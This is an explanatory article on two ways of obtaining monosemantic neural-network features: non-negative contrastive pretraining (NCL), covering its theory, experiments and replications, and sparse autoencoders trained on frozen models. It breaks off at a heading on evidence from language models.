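# Two ways to get monosemantic features: changing pretraining or modifying a frozen model

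## What are monosemantic features, and what are the two ways to get them?

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers that determine its output. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of these networks and want to know what each number stands for. Often a number has no single meaning. It may rise both for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. A feature that responds to one concept is *monosemantic*, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is *polysemantic*. Researchers have two main ways to get monosemantic features. They can change how they train the network so that its own numbers are monosemantic, or they can leave a trained network unchanged and train a separate module to convert its numbers into more monosemantic ones.

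### Vectors, pretraining and frozen networks

A network represents each input as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a dimension, which many papers call a neuron. For example, an image network might represent each photograph as a vector of 512 numbers, and the 37th number would be the value of dimension 37. Loosely speaking, a photograph activates a dimension when the value of that dimension is well away from zero.

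The vectors depend on the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it that training adjusts. Large networks are usually trained in two phases. Pretraining uses a large amount of unlabelled data, and fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further using a much smaller set of examples labelled by humans. Freezing a network means no longer adjusting its weights. A frozen network always gives the same vector for the same photograph, and anything developers build on top of it has to work with that vector.

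Linear probing is the simplest way to build on a network's features. The experimenter freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its features. For each class, the classifier multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then picks the class with the highest total. Because the classifier can do little more than reweight the dimensions, its accuracy depends largely on how useful the features are.

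### One concept or several

The neuron that responds to both cats and cars is an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024). They point out that if every neuron represented one concept, we could understand a network by describing its neurons and the connections between them, but polysemantic neurons prevent this.

*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two ways of getting monosemantic features, and its 2024 preprint also examines single dimensions of an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues pretrained this network on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its vectors with 90% of the labels wrong. For each class, they then found the dimension the classifier relied on most. The photographs that most strongly activated the dimension for "jeans",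 the class with the lowest accuracy, belonged to different classes. For "boathouse", the class with the highest accuracy, the top photographs all had the same label. These two dimensions come from the extremes of one network, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how common either kind is.

Whether two concepts are "unrelated" is partly a human judgement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. A neuron that looks polysemantic to us might therefore respond to a single concept we have no word for. The survey also defines polysemanticity more strictly than most, by requiring that both concepts produce large activations in the neuron and that changing those activations changes the model's behaviour for both. Looking at the top photographs,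 as in the jeans example, tests only the first requirement.

### Measuring it: semantic consistency

Zhang and colleagues measure monosemanticity with *semantic consistency*, a score they take from earlier work on non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), the pretraining method they test. For one dimension, the score is

semantic consistency = (activating images in the most frequent class) ÷ (all activating images).

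Suppose 40 images activate a dimension, and 30 of them show boathouses. The score is 30/40, or 75%, whether the other ten all show jeans or come from ten different classes.

The measure is easy to compute, but it depends heavily on the labels. A dimension that responded only to striped fur would be monosemantic in the ordinary sense, yet it would score low if the dataset had separate classes for tigers, zebras and tabby cats. A dimension that only one image activates scores 100%, which is very little evidence that it is monosemantic. The score also treats weak and strong activations alike, even though many neurons in language models seem to respond to one thing at their strongest activations but respond to other things at lower values.

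In the published comparison, the ordinary network scored 1.0 on both image datasets. NCL scored 8.2 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and 12.3 on ImageNet-100. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the separate module that Zhang and colleagues trained on the frozen ordinary network, scored 3.1 and 7.2. These figures appear to be percentages. If so, the ordinary network has the lowest possible score, because a dimension that activates for every image would score 1% with 100 classes of equal size. Part of the gap may come from what counts as an activation, since values that can be positive or negative are hardly ever exactly zero. NCL's 12.3% would mean that only about one activating image in eight belongs to the most frequent class. "Monosemantic" is a matter of degree in this literature, and these features are monosemantic mostly in comparison with the ordinary network's.

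### Why networks end up with polysemantic neurons

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions in its vector space. A direction is a fixed mixture of dimensions, such as "dimension 3 up, dimension 8 down by half as much".

A model can benefit from storing two features in one dimension. Suppose a single dimension, h, has to carry features x₁ and x₂, each of them zero or positive. Training can arrive at h = x₁ − x₂. The next layer can then read x₁ as ReLU(h), which is h if h is positive and zero otherwise, and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and both readings are right. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3 and the readings are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. But if each feature is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the other, both are present in only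 one input out of ten thousand. Reserving the dimension for x₁ would lose x₂ in one input out of a hundred. Sharing the dimension therefore causes fewer errors, but the dimension no longer represents a single feature.

A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features along these directions interfere slightly, so one feature's presence looks like the faint presence of others. The network's non-linear steps can filter out much of that noise.

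Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training does find such arrangements, at least in very small networks. Their model squeezes a vector x of artificial features into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is its transpose, and b is a vector of constants. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. With two dimensions and five features that are nearly always present, the network keeps the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When the features are rare, it stores more of them, although they then interfere with one another.

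A variant of the model with a ReLU on the middle layer shows how this affects single neurons. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when each feature was present in at least about half of the inputs. When each feature was present in only 5 to 8% of inputs, the network represented eight features with its five neurons, and every neuron was polysemantic. At frequencies in between, some neurons were monosemantic and others polysemantic. Real language models presumably have to handle much rarer features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence. Language models contain information about them even though they presumably appear less than once in a million tokens (the word fragments that such models read).

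Toy models cannot establish that superposition is the cause of polysemanticity in large networks, and there are other possible causes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition and polysemanticity as related but distinct, with superposition as a possible cause of *some* polysemantic neurons. Bereska and Gavves list two other possible causes. A network might have enough dimensions for its concepts but still represent them along directions that do not line up with its neurons. Noise during training, such as randomly switching neurons off, might also lead the network to spread one concept over several neurons. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its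 own.

The cause of polysemanticity affects which method to choose. If concepts merely fail to line up with neurons, a training constraint that aligns them could in principle work without making the model worse. If there are more concepts than dimensions, any method has to either drop some concepts or use more dimensions.

### The two strategies

In the *pretraining strategy*, developers change the training objective, constrain the features, or change the architecture to produce a network whose own dimensions are monosemantic. Users can read these dimensions directly. The strategy doesn't change the data or the model's eventual use, but a company that wants to understand a model it has already trained would have to train another one. Zhang and colleagues test NCL, which forbids negative values in the output features, as their example. Papers also call these methods *intrinsic*.

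The *post-hoc strategy* starts after pretraining. Researchers freeze the network, run many inputs through it, collect the resulting vectors and train a separate module on them. The network keeps its polysemantic neurons, and the monosemantic features exist only in the module. An SAE, for instance, rebuilds each vector from a code in which few entries are active, and researchers interpret these entries, called latents. The code can be much longer than the original vector, so this strategy can easily add dimensions.

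Architectural changes belong to the pretraining strategy, since a network has to be trained with the new parts for them to shape its features. One example is the softmax linear unit, which replaces the usual activation function. According to Bereska and Gavves, it increased the number of monosemantic neurons but made other neurons less interpretable. Another candidate is the mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each input, so it can have many more neurons for a similar amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected such models to have less superposition, though they offered this as an illustration and did not claim it was the right path.

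Concept bottleneck models are harder to classify. Their designers choose a list of human concepts in advance and force the network to make its predictions through them. This happens during training, as in the pretraining strategy, but Barez and colleagues distinguish these models from what they call interpretability by design because a bottleneck fixes *which* concepts the network may use, whereas a constraint such as sparsity (few active units or few connections) lets the network learn its own. A method with a fixed list cannot reveal concepts nobody thought of, which is a serious gap for safety work.

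Adding constraints during fine-tuning falls between the two strategies. Zhang and colleagues take a network with ordinary pretraining and fine-tune it with a ReLU on its features, so that they cannot be negative. This leaves pretraining unchanged, but the network is no longer frozen because its weights change. Their method for language models, MonoLoRA, is even harder to classify. Like a post-hoc method, it keeps the original weights fixed, and it trains a small add-on with ReLUs inside it. But unlike an SAE used only for reading, the add-on changes the model's output.

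### Where the distinction comes from

Both strategies draw on work from well before 2022. Researchers studying "disentangled" representations had long tried to train generative models in which each dimension matched one factor, such as lighting or rotation. Zhang and colleagues judge the results on real tasks "quite unsatisfactory". SAEs build on decades of work in sparse coding, which represents a signal as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary.

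*Toy Models of Superposition* gives the clearest early statement of the choice, under the heading "Three Ways Out". The first way is to create models without superposition. The second is to take a model that has superposition and find an *overcomplete basis*, meaning a set with more feature directions than dimensions. The third combines the two, for instance by training a model with less superposition so that the later search is easier. Elhage and colleagues thought all three were feasible if the model did not need to be competitive, but very difficult for large language models.

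The debate still centers on the drawbacks of each approach. In the toy models, penalizing the size of the activations was enough to remove superposition, but the networks then did their task less well. A network of n neurons with superposition probably performs like a considerably larger one without it. Searching for features after training leaves the model's performance intact but has other problems. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and the features found are "virtual neurons", which don't correspond directly to the network's visible parts. For a large language model, the search might involve a table of activations with millions of columns and billions of rows. Interference between features also discourages superposition during pretraining, whereas a later search has to work with however much superposition remains.

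Bereska and Gavves drew a broader distinction in their taxonomy of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer networks. One of their four criteria is the learning phase, which separates post-hoc methods, applied to trained models, from intrinsic methods, which make a model more interpretable during training. Ten of the eleven kinds of method in their table are post-hoc, including SAEs, which suggests where most of the field's effort had gone by 2024. Elsewhere in the review, they made the narrower comparison between training without superposition and ordinary training followed by an SAE. They were doubtful about the first approach, and thought that engineering monosemanticity might be impractical until far more computing power was available.

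Zhang and colleagues cite this review when they divide the methods for monosemantic features into intrinsic and post-hoc, applying to one goal a distinction that Bereska and Gavves had made for the whole field. They leave out the hybrids and describe "two primary strategies": improving the pretraining algorithm and modifying the features downstream. They added a direct test, using one method for each strategy. All three sets of features came from ResNet-18, a small image architecture. One network had ordinary contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to tell matching pairs of images from non-matching ones. A second had the same pretraining plus the non-negativity constraint of NCL. For the post-hoc strategy, they froze the ordinary network, trained an SAE on its output, and gave the linear classifier the SAE's latents instead of the original vector.

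## How does a non-negativity constraint in pretraining make features monosemantic?

The NCL network in that comparison differs from the ordinary one only by a ReLU on the vectors that training compares. The photographs and the loss formula are the same. Ordinary contrastive pretraining leaves the meaning of single dimensions undetermined, and the ReLU settles it.

### Contrastive learning and the one change

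Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The training program makes two randomly altered copies of a photograph, for instance by blurring it or shifting its colours. These copies form a positive pair, and altered copies of other, randomly picked photographs serve as negatives. Training adjusts the weights so that the positive pair get similar vectors and the negatives get vectors dissimilar to the pair's.

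Similarity here means the inner product, which is what you get by multiplying two vectors dimension by dimension and adding up the results. Write f(x) for the vector of image x, x₊ for the other copy of the same photograph, and xᵢ⁻ for the negatives. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is the average over many images of

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x₊)) ÷ ( exp(f(x)·f(x₊)) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)) ) ]

The fraction is close to one when the true partner is much more similar to x than any negative is. With a single negative and both inner products equal to 2, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the inner product with the negative drops to 0, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

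SimCLR, the standard method that NCL builds on, uses a network with two parts. A backbone such as ResNet-18 turns the image into a vector, and a small network called the projector turns that vector into a second one, which is used to compute the loss. After pretraining, developers usually discard the projector and classify images from the backbone's vector, because this works better than using the projector's output.

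In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) passed the projector's output through a ReLU before computing the loss, giving f₊(x) = ReLU(f(x)), and otherwise kept SimCLR's default settings. The constraint therefore applies to the projector's output, not the backbone's.

### Rotation symmetry

InfoNCE depends on the vectors only through their inner products, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those products unchanged. If one set of vectors is optimal, every rotated version of it is too. Wang and colleagues call this rotation symmetry and show that it affects any unconstrained loss that depends only on inner products or distances between pairs of vectors.

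A network with two dimensions might represent a cat as (1, 0) and a car as (0, 1). The inner product is 0, and each dimension responds to only one of the images. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the cat to (0.71, 0.71) and the car to (−0.71, 0.71). The inner product is −0.5 + 0.5, which is still 0, so the loss is the same. But both dimensions now respond to both images. The second has the same value for cat and car, and the first distinguishes them only by its sign. Ordinary contrastive training doesn't favour the readable version over the infinitely many rotated ones. This is the misalignment between concepts and neurons that Bereska and Gavves list as an alternative to superposition.

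The non-negativity constraint rules out this rotation because the car's first entry would be −0.71. Any other rotation of these two vectors would also make at least one entry negative. The only rearrangement left is to swap the two dimensions, which still leaves one feature in each. Clipping the negative entry to zero with a ReLU would satisfy the constraint but increase the loss. The vectors would become (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0.71), with an inner product of 0.5, so the cat and the car, which are a negative pair, would be more similar than before.

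The non-negativity constraint also makes the features sparse. In an ordinary network, two images can activate the same dimensions and still have an inner product of zero, because positive and negative terms cancel. When no entry is negative, the inner product is zero only if no dimension is active for both images. Pushing negative pairs apart therefore reduces the overlap between their active dimensions. Images that still activate the same dimension are mostly those that training did not separate, and these tend to be images of the same kind.

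### The link to matrix factorisation

The exact version of this argument uses a close relative of InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss, which HaoChen and colleagues introduced in 2021:

L = −2 E[ f(x)·f(x₊) ] + E[ (f(x)·f(x⁻))² ]

Here E means an average, first over positive pairs and then over pairs drawn at random. HaoChen and colleagues showed that minimising this loss amounts to factorising a matrix. Imagine a table with one row and one column for every possible altered image. The entry for x and x′ is P(x, x′), the probability that the two turn up as a positive pair. This is the co-occurrence matrix. Divide each entry by √(P(x)P(x′)), where P(x) is the probability of drawing x at all, and call the result Ā. Then collect the network's vectors in a second matrix F, whose row for image x is √P(x) f(x). The squared gap between Ā and FFᵀ at a single entry is

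( P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)) − √(P(x)P(x′)) f(x)·f(x′) )²
= constant − 2 P(x, x′) f(x)·f(x′) + P(x)P(x′) (f(x)·f(x′))²

Summing over the whole table turns the middle term into the average over positive pairs and the last term into the average over random pairs. The total is the spectral loss plus a constant.

Ordinary contrastive training looks for any F with FFᵀ close to Ā, while NCL also requires F to have no negative entries. This constrained problem is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Lee and Seung made it well known in 1999 by applying it to photographs of faces. Each of their non-negative components covered one region of the face, whereas the components from principal component analysis, which can be negative, had no clear meaning. NCL factorises the table of which images count as variants of one another, rather than the pixels. That table has too many rows to store, so contrastive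 training samples pairs from it.

Suppose, for example, that there are only four altered images, two of cats and two of cars, all equally likely, and that each positive pair is two independent draws from the same class. Then P(x) is 1/4, and P(x, x′) is 1/8 within a class and 0 across classes, so each entry of Ā is 1/2 within a class and 0 across classes. An F with rows (0.71, 0) for cats and (0, 0.71) for cars reproduces Ā. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which also reproduce Ā. NMF allows only the first F, or the same F with its columns swapped.

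### What the theorems guarantee, and when

Wang and colleagues generalise this example. They assume that the images come from m hidden classes, which may be finer than the labels in the dataset (one type of car, say), and that the two images in a positive pair are independent draws from one hidden class. If the network has m output dimensions, the following vector minimises the non-negative spectral loss:

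φ(x) = [ P(c₁|x)/√P(c₁), …, P(cₘ|x)/√P(cₘ) ]

P(c|x) is the probability that image x belongs to class c, and P(c) is how common the class is. Each dimension is thus a scaled probability of a single class, which makes it highly monosemantic. An image that belongs to only one class activates only one dimension. In ordinary contrastive learning, the optimal solution consists of the matrix's eigenvectors, which have entries of mixed sign and can't be interpreted as class probabilities.

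With rotation symmetry, training might find a less monosemantic solution even when a monosemantic one is optimal, because both can have the same loss. To rule this out, every optimal solution must have the same features up to order and scale, a property called *identifiability*. NCL has this property under the further assumption that each hidden class contains at least one image that belongs to no other hidden class.

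The proof uses the fact that any two exact factorisations of Ā differ only by a matrix T that rotates or reflects the vectors. If an image belongs only to class c, its vector has a single non-zero entry, so T maps it to a multiple of row c of T. The result must be non-negative, so row c cannot have negative entries. With one such image for every class, no row of T has negative entries. The rows of T are also orthogonal, and two non-negative orthogonal rows cannot both be non-zero in the same column. Each row therefore has only one non-zero entry, so T can only reorder the dimensions.

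If the classes have no such images, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose two classes are equally common and every image is a blend of them, with class probabilities of either (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7). Rotating both vectors by 23 degrees gives (0.53, 0.55) and (0, 0.76). No entry is negative and the inner product is still 0.42, so the loss is the same for both versions. In the rotated version, however, the second dimension responds strongly to both kinds of image and no longer tracks either class. The readable solution is still optimal, but training need not reach it.

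Wang and colleagues tested whether real data meets the assumption by counting the dimensions each CIFAR-10 image activates in a trained NCL network. About 70% of the images activated fewer than 20 dimensions, and the lowest count was two, for 16 images. They conclude that the assumption is approximately true. The theorem requires images with only one active dimension, and they found none, although noise in training could explain this. In a second, more convincing check, they built positive pairs from two different images with the same CIFAR-10 label, which made the ten labels the hidden classes. Most of the activation in the NCL network then fell on about ten dimensions, while activation in the ordinary network wasn't concentrated in any small group.

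The assumption of independent draws is shakier. Critics have called it unrealistic because two altered copies of one photograph resemble each other far more than two photographs of the same class do. Wang and colleagues answer that the hidden classes can be as fine as necessary, even to the point where every photograph is its own class. The theorem still holds in that case, but it needs one dimension per hidden class, and a dimension that responds to a single photograph is hardly what anyone means by a concept. The guarantee is interesting only if the hidden classes are of intermediate size, and the theory doesn't establish whether they are.

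It also doesn't cover networks with fewer dimensions than hidden classes, the situation superposition describes. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) later addressed this situation for supervised learning. Zhou and Klindt assume that a set of underlying variables generates the data and determines the labels. Suppose the network has exactly as many neurons as there are variables. If activations can't be negative, and the network has the smallest average squared activation among equally accurate solutions, then each neuron encodes one variable. If the network has fewer neurons than variables, the best solution generally distorts the variables non-linearly, and no linear readout recovers them. In simulations with eight variables, a non-linear network fitted the labels better than a linear one when it had fewer than eight neurons. With eight or more, both fitted almost perfectly.

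The simulations also show that non-negativity works only on suitable data. When the underlying variables lay on a sphere, as earlier theory had assumed, each neuron still represented a mixture of them, even with a ReLU on the output. When the variables were non-negative and sparse, the same ReLU led each neuron to represent one variable, although training took longer. Studies of linear autoencoders, simple networks that rebuild their input, reach a similar conclusion. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) explains why non-negativity combined with low activation makes neurons selective for single factors. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) gives the exact conditions that the data must meet, which do not require the factors to be statistically independent. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) also gives an exact condition,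 "tight scattering", which depends on both the data and how the factors are mixed. These results are not theorems about NCL, but they suggest that the need for suitable samples isn't specific to one proof.

### The experiments of 2024

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, once with SimCLR and once with NCL. About 90% of the entries in an image's NCL vector were zero, compared with almost none in its SimCLR vector. They also tried a more familiar way to get sparse features, penalising the sum of the absolute values, on CIFAR-10 with the spectral loss. The penalty made only 0.03% of the entries zero and lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.2%. Under the same loss, NCL made 70% of the entries zero and reached 88.6% accuracy.

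The SEPIN score measures disentanglement without labels by estimating how much information about the image a dimension carries that all the other dimensions lack. On ImageNet-100, the best single dimension scored 0.88 in the ordinary network and 7.43 in the NCL network (both multiplied by 100). The top hundred dimensions averaged 0.69 and 3.87, but the averages over all dimensions were nearly the same, at 0.47 and 0.48. The remaining NCL dimensions must therefore carry less information of their own, on average, than those in the ordinary network. NCL seems to concentrate distinct information in a minority of its dimensions rather than improving all of them.

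Linear probing accuracy on ImageNet-100, often the headline result, rose from 68.7% with SimCLR to 69.4% with NCL. The probe used the backbone's vector, which the constraint does not touch directly, so the result is evidence that NCL trains a backbone at least as good as SimCLR's but does not show how useful the monosemantic features themselves are. A feature-selection experiment is a better test of that because it used the projector's output. With all 2,048 dimensions, a linear classifier reached 68.9% on NCL features and 66.8% on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues then ranked the dimensions by their average activation and kept the top 512. Accuracy on NCL features stayed at 68.9%, but it fell to 64.3% with 512 dimensions picked at random, so the ranking does find the dimensions that matter. Accuracy on the ordinary features dropped only to 66.5%, presumably because they spread their information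 evenly. NCL's advantage is a little clearer in image retrieval, where the task was to find images of the same class as a query. Cutting to 512 dimensions left NCL's score at 14.2 and lowered the ordinary network's from 10.9 to 10.2.

Some of NCL's dimensions are dead, meaning that no image activates them. In one case, 86 of 512 were dead. A ReLU passes no gradient back when its input is negative, so once a dimension is negative for every image, training cannot revive it. Wang and colleagues tried keeping the ReLU outputs but computing the gradients as if the network had used GELU, a smooth function that resembles ReLU and has some slope below zero. This helped on the two CIFAR datasets but did worse than plain ReLU on ImageNet-100, and they did not pursue it further.

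The evidence was also narrow because it came from a small architecture and datasets with at most 100 classes, and because the clearest measure of monosemanticity, semantic consistency, needs class labels. The experimenters also tested a supervised version of the loss, and other researchers have since applied non-negativity to language models.

### Replications and extensions

The NCL paper and *Beyond Interpretability*, which compares NCL with SAEs, have the same two lead authors, so results from other groups are especially useful. Two papers from 2026 retrained NCL as a baseline for their own methods.

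Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, largely reproduced the original result. On ImageNet-100, linear probing gave 69.6% for NCL and 68.3% for SimCLR, and on CIFAR-10 the two were level. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, found NCL slightly less accurate than SimCLR. In their setup, which gives higher accuracy overall, NCL reached 82.6% on the backbone's vector and 76.9% on the projector's output, compared with 83.4% and 77.9% for SimCLR. The GELU fix made almost no difference, giving 82.8% and 76.7%. These experiments suggest that NCL raises or lowers accuracy on these datasets by about a point, depending on the setup.

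Kuang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the entries in NCL's vectors were non-zero. When they put the same ReLU on VICReg, a pretraining method that uses no negatives and instead keeps the dimensions varied and uncorrelated, 71% of the entries stayed non-zero. Evidently a ReLU doesn't produce sparse features on its own. It needs a loss that pushes the inner products of different images towards zero, as the cancellation argument implies. Kuang and colleagues' own method, which also uses no negatives, gets sparsity another way, by training each dimension to follow a bell curve with its negative values set to zero. Shifting the curve controls how many entries are zero. Their tests measure accuracy, sparsity and statistical independence, so they show that non-negativity carries over to other kinds of pretraining but give little evidence of whether the resulting dimensions are monosemantic.

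Cui and colleagues report semantic consistency of 53.8% for NCL on CIFAR-10, 9.9% on CIFAR-100 and 14.9% on ImageNet-100. The ordinary network scored 10%, 1% and 1%, again the lowest possible values. Cui and colleagues count a dimension as active if its value differs from zero by more than 0.00001, so here too part of the gap comes from how activation is defined.

NCL's consistency scores depend heavily on the setup. On ImageNet-100, widening the output from 256 to 4,096 dimensions raised consistency from 6.7% to 17.6%, as one would expect if narrow networks have fewer dimensions than hidden classes. With the larger ResNet-50, consistency was only 6.4%. On CIFAR-100, increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 images, which gives each image more negatives, raised consistency from 9.9% to 20.0% but lowered accuracy from about 61% to 55%. Dead dimensions may be a bigger problem than the original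 figure of 86 suggests. Cui and colleagues report an activation ratio, apparently the share of dimensions that are not dead, of 95% for NCL on CIFAR-10 but below 50% on ImageNet-100.

They attribute the low consistency to conflicts in training. For example, a bird and a plane may both appear against a blue sky. Two copies of the bird photograph share the sky, so the loss raises the "sky" dimension, but it lowers that dimension when the plane serves as a negative example. Their method, BayesNCL, adds a gate that learns to switch off such common dimensions, and it raises consistency on ImageNet-100 from 14.9% to 36.1%.

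Cui and colleagues' examples, however, show how much the measure's dependence on class labels matters. They looked at the images that most strongly activate some of NCL's least consistent dimensions. One dimension responded to grass, whatever animal stood on it. Another responded to human faces and bodies, which appear in photographs labelled as musical instruments or tools, and a third to blue backgrounds such as water, sky and snow. Cui and colleagues treat these as failures to separate content from context. But grass is a single concept, and the dimension scores badly only because no class matches it. The same is true of the dimensions that their gate suppresses, one of which responds to grid patterns in cages, window blinds and keyboards. At least part of BayesNCL's gain may therefore come from removing readable features that do not match a label. Dimensions that activated less often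 also tended to be more consistent, with a rank correlation between frequency and consistency near −0.9 throughout NCL's training on CIFAR-100. An NCL score of 15% may understate how many of its dimensions represent something recognisable, and differences between methods on this measure are hard to interpret without looking at the images.

The constraint also extends to models trained on pairs of images and captions. Wang and colleagues worked out the theory for this case, in which the matrix to factorise has images as rows and texts as columns. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) applied the constraint in *Sparse CLIP* and cite the NMF result to explain why it works. In their small-scale tests, adding a ReLU alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered only when they also made the output layer much wider, and widening it without the ReLU brought no such improvement.

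## How does a sparse autoencoder find monosemantic features in a frozen model?

After ordinary contrastive pretraining, the cat and the car from the earlier example may lie at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). NCL prevents this during training, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves the vectors unchanged and learns the directions they point in. If one latent measures how far a vector extends along (0.71, 0.71) and another does the same for (−0.71, 0.71), the cat's code is (1, 0) and the car's is (0, 1), so each latent responds to only one image.

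### Encoding and decoding

The vectors x that an SAE learns from come from one layer of the frozen network. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used 8 billion such vectors from a small language model. They then trained an encoder, which turns x into a code z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_pre

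The encoder computes a score for each latent by taking the inner product of x − b_pre with one row of the matrix W_enc and adding a constant from b_enc. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results, and adds back the constant vector b_pre.

Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the code, weighted by λ. The directions must have length one because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions long.

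The penalty favors some directions over others. Two latents along the original axes could rebuild the cat perfectly, but their values would add up to 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41. A single latent along (0.71, 0.71) can do the same with a value of 1. No term in the loss measures whether a latent matches a concept. Instead, the method assumes that only a few of the network's concepts are present in any one input, so that the code with the lowest penalty is also the one in which each latent represents one concept.

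### Why the code is wider than the input

The extra latents let the SAE represent the concepts in superposition, which outnumber the layer's dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

When the code is wider than the input x, there are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many codes rebuild the same x. Sparsity makes it possible to choose among them. Without it, an SAE with two latents per dimension could copy the input, using ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) for the first dimension and so on. It would reconstruct x perfectly, but its latents would be as polysemantic as the neurons.

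Extreme sparsity doesn't guarantee good latents either. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent at a time could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, but we would learn nothing from those latents.

The latents also change with the width of the code. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in an SAE with 512 latents, and three in an SAE with 4,096. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters in base64 strings, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. They call this feature splitting and conjecture that the small SAE gives a coarse summary of a finer set of features. If so, getting the width exactly right matters less than it might seem. Feature splitting also means that what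 counts as one concept depends on how finely the SAE divides features.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three concepts along directions of length one, at 120 degrees to each other:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two of them is −0.5. Suppose also that an SAE has learned exactly these directions, that it uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and that all its constants are zero.

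If only the first concept is present, the input is a and the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, leaving the code (1, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 1 × a, which equals the input. The same works for b and c, so three latents can separate three concepts that share two dimensions.

If the first two concepts are present together, the input is a + b. The score for a is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the score for b is also 0.5, and the score for c is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns 0.5a + 0.5b, which is half the size of the input. The SAE has picked out the right concepts but understates both, because each one lowers the other's score. Rescaling doesn't fix this, because doubling the encoder's weights would make the SAE rebuild a + b exactly but rebuild a alone at twice its size.

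A slower algorithm could fix the error by repeatedly encoding what is left over and adding the result to the code. The leftover here is 0.5a + 0.5b, so the values for a and b would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, approaching 1. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the usual SAE encoder has the form of the first step of such an algorithm, with learned weights instead of fixed ones. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder because it can handle very large datasets and because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

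Overlaps are usually much smaller in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, but they can still cause false activations. If two directions have an inner product of 0.1, an input with only the first concept gives the second latent a score of 0.1. A constant of −0.1 in b_enc would remove this false activation but would also lower every genuine activation by 0.1. Overlap is one reason to be careful when interpreting weak activations.

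### Other ways to control sparsity

The penalty on total activation also makes latents activate too weakly. If an input has size 1 along a single latent's direction and the latent's activation is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of the correct 1, even though no other concept interferes.

Gao and colleagues therefore used an older alternative called TopK. It keeps the K largest scores, sets all the others to zero, and drops the penalty:

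z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre)), with loss ‖x − x′‖²

One test for shrinkage was to hold a trained SAE's directions and choice of active latents fixed, then search for the latent values that best rebuilt the input. In SAEs with the penalty, these values tended to be larger than the encoder's. TopK SAEs had no such bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error, so TopK must have other advantages.

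TopK's drawback is that a simple input gets as many active latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU sets a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs instead change the reconstruction objective. They arrange the latents in nested groups and train each group to reconstruct the input on its own, so the smallest group has to represent the input in broad terms.

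Dead latents are a problem for all of these, as dead dimensions are for NCL. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder weights to match the decoder's directions and added a loss term that trained dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

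### Evidence from language models

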